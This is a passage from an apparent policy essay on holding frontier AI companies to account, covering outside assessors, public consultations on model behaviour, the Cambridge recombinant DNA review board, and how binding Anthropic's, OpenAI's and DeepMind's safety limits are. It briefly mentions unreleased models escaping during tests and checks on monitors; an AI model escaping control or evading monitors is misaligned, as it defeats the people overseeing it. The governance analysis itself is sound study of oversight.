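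Charnock and colleagues reply that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the company controls the computers and can check what leaves the building. They also suggest a waiting period before assessors may join a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. An AI company's own researchers can often move straight to a rival, so a carefully vetted assessor might pose less risk than those researchers do. This is a good argument for letting assessors see sensitive material, but it does not settle how much they should publish.

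#### Dependence on the company

Donors fund METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and it accepts no payment from the companies it assesses. But it uses free model access and computing credits from them, and it cannot do this kind of work without their permission, so it has a reason to be lenient if it wants to be invited back. Companies participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw at any point and redact any non-public information.

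METR's record is reassuring. It published its criticism of Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic still gave it much greater access five months later. It then published the November findings in the month that Anthropic planned to go public. But another company might be less tolerant, so the contract matters more than the relationship. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before publication. That might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would make favourable reports much less informative, because readers would never see the unfavourable ones. A better contract would guarantee access for a fixed term and let the assessors say publicly if the company ended it early.

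#### Too few reviewers

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Large banks have teams of resident examiners who draw on decades of established practice. Krell expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks their findings should be treated as pilot results.

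Krell is right that six people cannot check everything, but they can find serious problems. One person did so at Anthropic in three weeks. When a small team finds no problems, its report gives little information about the areas the team did not check, so the assessors should publish what they left out.

The shortage also affects other work, because evaluators who move into a company's offices have less time to test models before release. Relying on one organisation is also risky. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, so a mistaken assumption at METR could affect several reviews at once. Standard contracts would make it easier for new groups to start, and companies could rotate assessors or have two teams examine the same system separately.

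#### Findings that nobody must act on

An assessor can publish a warning but usually cannot stop the developer from going ahead. Even a body with the right to request a review might not use it. Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so.

Publishing a review's findings can still influence a developer. Within a month of METR publishing its findings, Anthropic had declared that its threshold was met and delayed pretraining its next model. METR may have influenced both decisions, but Amodei had already called for slower progress in September.

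Charnock and colleagues want serious or unresolved problems to go to the board, and eventually to a government body if the company still does not deal with them. Until someone has the power to require the company to act, an assessor can at least retest the vulnerabilities from the last assessment to see whether the company has addressed them.

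## Asking the public

An outside assessor can find out whether a company's monitors work, but technical skill doesn't give anyone special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept or how a chatbot should treat them. Several AI companies have put these questions to the public, though they have usually kept the final decision for themselves.

### Four ways to involve people

The table uses one example, whether a chatbot should alert parents when a teenager seems to be in distress.

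| Method | In this example | What the organiser learns | What participants can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | The company announces its rule | Little, unless people complain | Nothing directly |
| Surveying | 1,000 people answer yes or no | What people think now, knowing what they already know | Only what the organiser chooses to act on |
| Deliberating | People hear from a psychiatrist and from teenagers who are unsafe at home, discuss the question, then answer | What people think after weighing the arguments, and why | The recommendation, including exceptions the organiser had not thought of; the organiser may still decline it |
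| Deciding | The company promises beforehand to follow the vote | Which rule people choose | The rule itself |

Surveys are cheap and can reach tens of thousands of people. Deliberation takes more of each person's time, so it usually involves fewer of them, but it suits questions that most people have never had a reason to think about.

### Anthropic's public constitution, 2023

Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write such a list for an experimental model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on each other's. The sample matched the adult population by age, gender,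 income and region. The researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot studies without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and ideas they thought a constitution could not implement, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. That was true of a chatbot in 2023, but an agent with access to email could report such activity, so the proposal would now deserve consideration.

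To choose among the 275, the researchers used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. They then multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement:

consensus score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.77. If 98% and 60% agree, it scores only 0.59, although 79% of people overall agree with it when the groups are the same size. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

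*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a minority large enough to form its own voting group, but not a smaller one. If 5% of the people in each group reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement scores 0.90 and easily gets in, even if those 5% are the people it would hurt.

About half the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

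The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost equally on general knowledge and school mathematics. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives it too little information. Human raters judged Anthropic's model very slightly more harmless.

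The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people can write principles a developer can use without making the model less capable. But the researchers could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also never asked participants how the model should handle conflicts between principles, which are often the hardest cases.

In the experiment, the votes largely determined the principles, but Anthropic did not adopt the list for its commercial models. In March 2024 it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

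### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec, 2025

OpenAI asked people to judge examples rather than write rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants did not have to read the Model Spec.

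OpenAI then had one of its reasoning models rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it looks. Ranking pairs of answers at random would agree with people half the time. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

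Researchers and an automated system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others, and set some aside on principle or because they were impractical. It published the data and lists of the changes it had and had not adopted, so outsiders can check some of its reasoning. But it did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

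The reviewers had a reasonable case for not simply following the rankings. A participant who approves of one persuasive political message has not considered what happens if someone sends a million of them. OpenAI also acknowledged that people judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional reliance. Those were the main objections its well-being council raised to ChatGPT's adult mode a few months later. Letting participants discuss these consequences might have produced advice that was harder to set aside.

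OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists this kind of consultation among the feedback methods the company is still investing in. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the whole Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. An assessor could check whether the 2025 changes that came from the public are still in the reorganised version.

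### The Stanford forums

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a method called Deliberative Polling to find out what people think about a subject after they have had time to discuss it. Organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefing materials, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. A control group answers the questions without joining the discussions, which helps show how much of any change in opinion came from deliberating.

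Meta used this method for a forum on generative AI with 1,545 people, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page. Participants discussed how chatbots should give advice and interact with people, Democracy Technologies reported. A recurring theme of Stanford's earlier forums on chatbots and agents was that people accepted many uses of chatbots provided that users were properly informed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*.

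In November 2025 Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports a sample of 503 people in India and the United States. If half came from each country, each country's results would have a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points, so the forum could detect large differences between the countries but not small ones.

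Its guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them. Both presuppose that companies will sell agents. *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, describes the project's related international consultation as exploring how much trust people would place in agents. Respondents can more easily answer "none" to that question than to the first two.

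Meta calls the participants' input "considered feedback". Each company is free to ignore it, and outsiders can trace its influence only if the companies publish what they changed in response.

### Anthropic's interviews and survey

Anthropic has used its own model, Claude, to interview more people than human interviewers could easily reach. It first tested the system on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 it invited everyone with a Claude account to take part, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did so within a week. The system asked a fixed set of questions and adapted its follow-ups to each answer. Claude then sorted the answers into categories.

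In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 81% of respondents said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted from it. Their most common worries were unreliable answers (27%), jobs and the economy (22%), and losing control over their lives and decisions (22%). People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A survey that sorted people into supporters and opponents of AI companions could easily have missed this overlap.

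The 80,508 participants were all Claude users who chose to take part, so they were not a random sample. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about a third of a percentage point, but that figure does not apply here, and recruiting more users in the same way would not make the sample random. Anthropic also asked about hopes before fears, and acknowledged that both the choice of participants and the question order could have made the answers more positive.

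Anthropic reached people who do not use AI through a separate survey by the polling company YouGov. Anthropic (2026) reports the answers of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, weighted to match the population. In the survey, 64% worried about AI causing job losses. This is not directly comparable with the 22% in the interviews, because survey respondents chose from a list of possible harms, while interviewees had to raise the subject themselves. The survey also provides evidence that a company would underestimate this worry if it listened only to users. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use AI at all.

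Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, while 43% trusted independent experts. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, and 27% chose slowing development for safety.

Anthropic decides how to use these findings. According to its *Societal Impacts* page, it turns such findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new tests and product improvements. When it published the interviews, it mainly described using them for further research, including a study of Claude's effects on people's wellbeing over time. Anthropic can learn a good deal from the findings about what people hope for and fear, but participants had no proposal to accept or reject, so nobody can say what share of their advice it adopted.

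### Scientists at Asilomar, residents in Cambridge

The best-documented case of residents reviewing a new technology comes from biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Some feared that bacteria carrying the new genes could escape a laboratory and spread disease or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists everywhere to put off the experiments that worried it most.

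The following February, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that Berg drew up the final guest list. Sixteen journalists came on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that the public had to take part in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed the letter.

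The organisers spent the last night writing a statement. Just before lunch the next day, Berg asked for a show of hands on it, and four or five people voted against. One of them, Stanley Cohen, protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. A day later a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

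Asilomar showed that experts can pause their own work and agree on rules within days. But nearly everyone who voted had a professional interest in restarting the research. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars have long criticised the meeting as insular self-regulation.

The question soon came up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory at P3, the second-highest of four levels of physical containment. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Harvard announced a public meeting in a newspaper's classified section in February 1976. The notice mentioned renovations for research on cells, tumours and viruses, but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. In June a local newspaper article alerted the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who held hearings that filled City Hall.

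According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed the two highest levels of containment. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the council later extended it by another three months. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

#### How the board worked

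A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the board. He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were already divided, and it would be hard to find any who knew the subject but had no fixed view of it. So he appointed residents, including a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor.

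Sullivan asked the board whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city. None of the members had experience in biological research, but they could hire consultants with Sullivan's approval and ask Harvard and MIT for laboratory plans and reports from their safety committees. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides much as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day.

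The board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH's rules, with additional local safeguards. Vellucci wanted a complete ban. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the ban failed and all eight of the board's proposals passed. The final vote on February 7, 1977 was 9–0, as Vellucci joined the others after his proposal had lost.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the recommendations law. Laboratories had to train all their staff, use weakened bacteria for P3 experiments, test the modified organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and investigate unusual illnesses among workers. Each institution's safety committee had to include a technician and a community member with no tie to it. A new city committee would review every proposal and visit the laboratories. The ordinance banned the most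 hazardous experiments, set fines of $200 a day, and allowed the health commissioner to close a laboratory that broke the rules.

#### What the rules cost and what they achieved

Some scientists resented the result. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city prohibited work the NIH allowed. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT or travel farther.

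Companies later found the rules useful. Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, considered other cities in 1980 but chose Cambridge, partly because the argument there was over and the surrounding towns were still unpredictable. By then the city's oversight had nearly lapsed. Its committee had lost too many members to function, and a 1978 ordinance had accidentally repealed the 1977 rules. Biogen negotiated with the city to restore them in a form that also covered manufacturing. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no such rules, but gave up on the site because residents and officials were so alarmed.

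The Boston area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and about 90 of its communities have rules of this kind. Scheffler argues that stable local regulation helped the industry grow. The rules did not prevent that growth, but Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed.

### Choices that shape the answer

Whoever selects the participants influences the result. Berg invited people who did the research, and Sullivan invited people who would live near it. For questions of value, such as how readily a chatbot should refuse, a random sample is a sensible starting point because no company has picked its members for their views. The organiser can then add people with more at stake, and should report their answers separately so that the majority's answers do not obscure them.

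The wording of the question matters as much. Sullivan's question was narrow enough to answer in a few months, but the board set aside the philosophical issues of genetic engineering as outside its task. In AI terms, Cambridge held a safety review and skipped much of the ethics review. OpenAI narrowed its consultation by selecting the prompts, whereas Polis let participants add their own statements. An organiser can combine these approaches by setting a main question and reserving time for questions that participants raise.

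Experts are most useful as witnesses. In Cambridge they explained the science and argued with each other, while the residents reached the verdict. The residents could request documents, so they did not have to rely on what each side volunteered. A panel reviewing a frontier model would need similar access, or at least testimony from assessors who have it. It should also help both sides with their presentations, because a panel can mistake a polished argument for better data. Cambridge Day judged that the scientists who favoured the research had the advantage in both.

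Timing limits what a company can usefully ask the public. The Cambridge board needed four months, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. No panel could examine every model at that pace, but one could examine the rules that apply to all of them, such as how much evidence of safety a release requires or which harms no commercial benefit can justify. A company should ask before it starts pretraining, when changing its plans is still fairly easy.

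Participants should also get a written reply. The company can list each recommendation, whether it accepted, changed or rejected it, the reason, and the name of the person who decided. It should set a deadline for the reply before the consultation starts. It can then send any reworded recommendation back to the participants and ask whether the new wording still matches what they meant, which OpenAI did not do in 2025.

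### Whether the public can judge a technical risk

Most people cannot tell whether a sandbox is secure, even after a few hours of briefing. Critics conclude that consulting the public replaces knowledge with guesswork.

The Cambridge board is the best evidence against them. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work. The residents accepted the research and added precautions that the national rules did not require, so they neither panicked nor simply deferred to the universities.

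The feared epidemics never came, so those precautions may have added little safety. But the experts at Asilomar had faced the same uncertainty, and the NIH did not substantially relax its own rules until the end of 1978. Experts also have their own interests. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued that some researchers' careers depended on exploiting discoveries quickly. An AI company's staff may also own shares in the company.

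One case with committed members and months of meetings does not show that every panel will do as well, and it is very weak evidence about someone who ranks 20 chatbot answers at home. It makes sense to have specialists estimate how likely a model is to cause harm, and to ask the public how much of that risk is acceptable and who should bear it.

Secrecy is a harder problem for AI than it was for biology. A panel cannot publish the details of an unpatched security flaw, and a company will not want to reveal its training methods. Panel members could sign confidentiality agreements, as jurors and company directors sometimes must, but then everyone else would have to take part of their reasoning on trust.

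### People the samples miss

The people most at risk from a model may be missing from the consultation about it. Anthropic's constitution project excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI and could not balance its sample by race, because the recruitment company did not track race. OpenAI required participants to read English. Anthropic's interviews reached only its own users, but a model can also harm people who don't use it. For example, the women and children whose pictures people altered with Grok may never have used Grok themselves.

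Even a random sample can miss a small group or include too few of its members to analyse separately. If 1% of the population has a condition that makes flattery from a chatbot dangerous, a sample of 1,000 will include only about 10 such people. A deliberating panel of 50 has about a 60% chance of including none (0.99⁵⁰). The organiser therefore has to recruit affected people deliberately, or consult groups that represent them.

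Workers can know things that neither experts nor neighbours do. In 1976 Science for the People surveyed 150 technicians, students and others at MIT and drew attention to inadequate training and a lack of clean places to eat. The Cambridge ordinance later required training for all laboratory staff. At an AI company, the equivalent workers would include contractors who grade disturbing content and on-call staff who answer alerts.

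### When consultation covers for a decision already made

A company that few people trust has a reason to seek the public's approval. It can choose an easy question, adopt the answers it likes, and say that the public shaped its product. Harvard's classified notice met a formal requirement for a public meeting but left out what residents most needed to know. OpenAI consulted its expert council about adult mode after telling its members it would go ahead.

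Defenders reply that even limited consultation can improve a product, and that a company has to start somewhere. OpenAI's study did change the Model Spec. Anthropic published survey results that were unflattering to AI companies, including itself, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted praise.

An assessor can test for this problem by asking the company to record its plan, and what would make it change that plan, before it consults anyone. If the plan is the same afterwards, the written answers should explain why. The assessor should also check whether the work stopped during the consultation. The Cambridge board, like OpenAI's participants, could only advise, but the disputed experiments were on hold while it met, and it reported to a city that had the power to close the laboratories.

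## Who can stop the work: company policies, boards and contracts

The Cambridge residents' advice mattered because the city could close a laboratory and Harvard could not overrule the decision. AI companies write most of their own limits, and the people who must obey a limit can often change it. A binding constraint is a limit that the people running the project cannot waive on their own authority, though someone else may be able to.

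### Four questions about any limit

An assessor can test whether a limit binds by asking four questions:

1. Who can trigger it? A rule about dangerous models does little if only the product team can declare a model dangerous.
2. Who can waive it? This includes anyone who can rewrite the rule.
3. Who can see a breach? If only the people who broke the rule know, nobody else can respond.
4. What does a breach cost, and who pays?

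One weakness in a company's policy can undo its other protections. For example, a company might promise not to release a model until an outside laboratory has tested its security. If the chief executive can amend that promise and release the model without the test, the laboratory has no power to stop the release.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on both its size and the chance of discovery. Suppose obeying a rule would delay a product at a cost of $100 million, and the fine for breaking the rule is $500 million. If there is a 10% chance that anyone finds out, the expected fine is $50 million, and a company that cared only about money would break the rule. At a 30% chance, the expected fine is $150 million, and the company would obey. Letting more people see the records can therefore deter violations as much as raising the fine. Companies also fear losing researchers or the public's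 trust, but those losses depend on discovery too.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic would have to adopt a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, quotes the policy's central promise that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to pause.

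Anthropic's promise to pause had an exception. In the first version, the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could lower its safeguards in a far more ordinary situation, if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic would have judged the other developer's safeguards itself, so the promise was never fully binding.

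Anthropic also changed the rules over time. Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these posed minimal risk. In the next version, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

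In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for them to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which they could do more easily with a jailbreak than with stolen weights. This reasoning was sensible, but Anthropic was setting the standard it had to meet, and the only visible consequence of falling short was having to admit it.

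### What version 3.0 replaced

Anthropic rewrote its policy on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards but moved the most demanding protections, such as security that could withstand government-backed thieves, into the recommendations.

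Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. In risk reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the catastrophic risk, but its own protections are weaker. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation applies. The first is unlikely because its rivals are so close, and the second is ruled out if even one competitor at that level fails to contain the risk.

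The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report and any plans that depend on it. Under a new rule, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if the executives' case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. The executives can still influence whether this rule applies, because they decide how to argue their case in the report.

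Anthropic (2026) explained that the old thresholds were much vaguer than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported left the question open, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. It added that governments had moved slowly and that some of the protections might be impossible for a single company, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

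### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. He argued that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement because it put staff under enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed the next threshold. They knew that declaring it had could force the company to stop work while its competitors continued. In his view, a company reduces risk more by setting goals that are ambitious but achievable. He gave the example of Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, which many busy teams had cooperated on because of the policy. He also doubted that any frontier company would slow down much because of a voluntary policy, and thought it better to admit this early than to scrap the promise on the day it applied.

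Critics accuse Anthropic of earning trust with a promise, then withdrawing the promise before it became hard to keep. Williams and Freund note that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

The exception would probably have let Anthropic carry on without breaking the letter of the old policy. That is a weak defence, since the exception was in a footnote and Anthropic benefited when people believed the stronger version. Karnofsky makes a good case that the rule was badly designed, but he does not justify letting people rely on it for more than two years.

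Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. In their account, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, because using the exception would have rewarded Anthropic for playing down the danger its own models added. They also welcome risk reports that cover models still in internal use. But Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They worry that competitors will copy the weaker promise without the extra openness. They would have liked more unconditional promises, such as one requiring board approval to deploy any model above a certain level of ability.

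Anthropic did slow down nine months later. It went public on November 19, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. Eleven days later it postponed its next pretraining run and, as Scripps News reported, paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei listed these among the company's voluntary actions. A company can evidently stop without a binding rule, even just after going public. But it can also restart at any time, and a different chief executive might not have stopped.

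### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Of these, version 3.2, issued in April, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role the most. The Trust can now request an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the trust can also declare that the public version of a risk report is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge. If it does so for a report on a "highly capable" model, an outside review becomes compulsory. Anthropic (2026) also ends its annual Public Benefit Report with commentary from the trustees.

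The trust cannot halt a training run or a release by itself. It also cannot block a change to the policy, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Its power to elect directors gives it more influence, but too slowly to affect a launch due next week.

The power to rewrite definitions matters because they affect how models are classified. For example, a model counts as highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI was merely keeping progress steady. Suppose AI research became harder, which would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it again. The threshold would not be met because the pace would be unchanged, even though half of the progress would depend on AI.

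Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not clear evidence of that. The argument is fair, but the change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August risk report, and METR later questioned the report's conclusion about this threshold.

An outside review is compulsory only when a redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is over the threshold. The company did not base its November declaration that the threshold had been met on its existing models, so it could argue that none of them is over it. The trust could settle the matter by requesting a review anyway, though the policy would allow Anthropic to keep the results private. The next report is due by February 2027, and whether the trustees request a review this time will be good evidence of how they see their job.

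### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that under these concessions "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

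According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI agreed that its directors must consider only the company's mission on safety and security issues, not what shareholders stand to gain. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in this area and can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. The company must also give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

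These promises limit OpenAI more strongly than a company policy does, because OpenAI made them to public officials and its executives cannot withdraw them by publishing a new version.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, which also caused delays. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee has used its power, but OpenAI has not published which models it delayed, why, or for how long. A formal delay could be anything from a two-day wait for a missing document to a two-month wait for a better safeguard.

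A power to halt releases does not cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which involved unreleased models. The committee's right of approval might extend to dangerous tests, but that depends on what "safety and security" means in the contract, and OpenAI has not published the wording. OpenAI also has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes in May and June. The *Preparedness Framework* predates the agreements and does not mention that the committee can halt a release.

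Critics also doubt that the committee can do so much work. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. Without such staff, the committee has to rely on what the company chooses to show it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That describes who does the daily work, but it leaves out that the nonprofit is supposed to check it.

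Its independence has improved slightly since September. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Paul Christiano's appointment on September 9 met that requirement about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, notes that the nonprofit's other nine directors still sit on both boards. If those nine supported a launch as directors of the company, they would have to change their minds to oppose it as directors of the nonprofit.

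Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined the committee to help reduce that risk. He also thinks outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot yet judge the committee that way, because neither its contract nor its reasons for delaying models are public.

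On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that this created a public nuisance and broke the law on unfair or fraudulent business practices. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the suit unfair. The suit shows that Bonta, who negotiated the agreements, is willing to take OpenAI to court. It reveals little about how he would respond if OpenAI ignored its committee, because he could have brought such claims without any agreement.

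### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of the board's members.

In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put the board in control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built. On paper this was a major concession, because Google would have paid for the technology without having the final say over its use.

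DeepMind's leaders also spent years negotiating for more legal independence from Google, and one idea was a structure like a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work.

The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards Google owned the laboratory and paid for its researchers and computers, and DeepMind had little to offer in exchange for independence. The reported agreement was also a private contract between Google and its own subsidiary, so no outsider could read or enforce it. OpenAI's agreements are better in this respect because the other parties are public officials.

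The table applies the four questions to these limits.

| Limit | Who can trigger it | Who can waive or change it | Who can see a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** promise to pause, 2023 to February 2026 | Anthropic's executives | Anthropic, through the exception or a new version | Mainly staff and the board | Reputation |
| **Anthropic:** policy of July 2026 | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the trust, for outside reviews | The board, after consulting the trust | At least 200 staff, who see full risk reports; outside reviewers in some cases | Reputation |
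| **OpenAI:** committee's power to halt releases | The committee | The committee in each case; the attorneys general have a say over the agreements | The committee and the attorneys general, mostly in private | Possible legal action |
| **DeepMind:** reported review agreement | The ethics board, once DeepMind had built general intelligence | Google and DeepMind | Nobody outside Google | None known |

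Only OpenAI's committee has a clear power to stop a release against the executives' wishes, and outsiders know the least about it. Anthropic discloses far more about its process but leaves most decisions to two officers.

### What employees can do

Employees are often the first to see a breach. Anthropic lets them report possible violations of its scaling policy anonymously or by name and choose who receives the report, with options including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must receive it. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly. In March 2026 it published an update that also lets employees ask informally whether something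 might be a violation.

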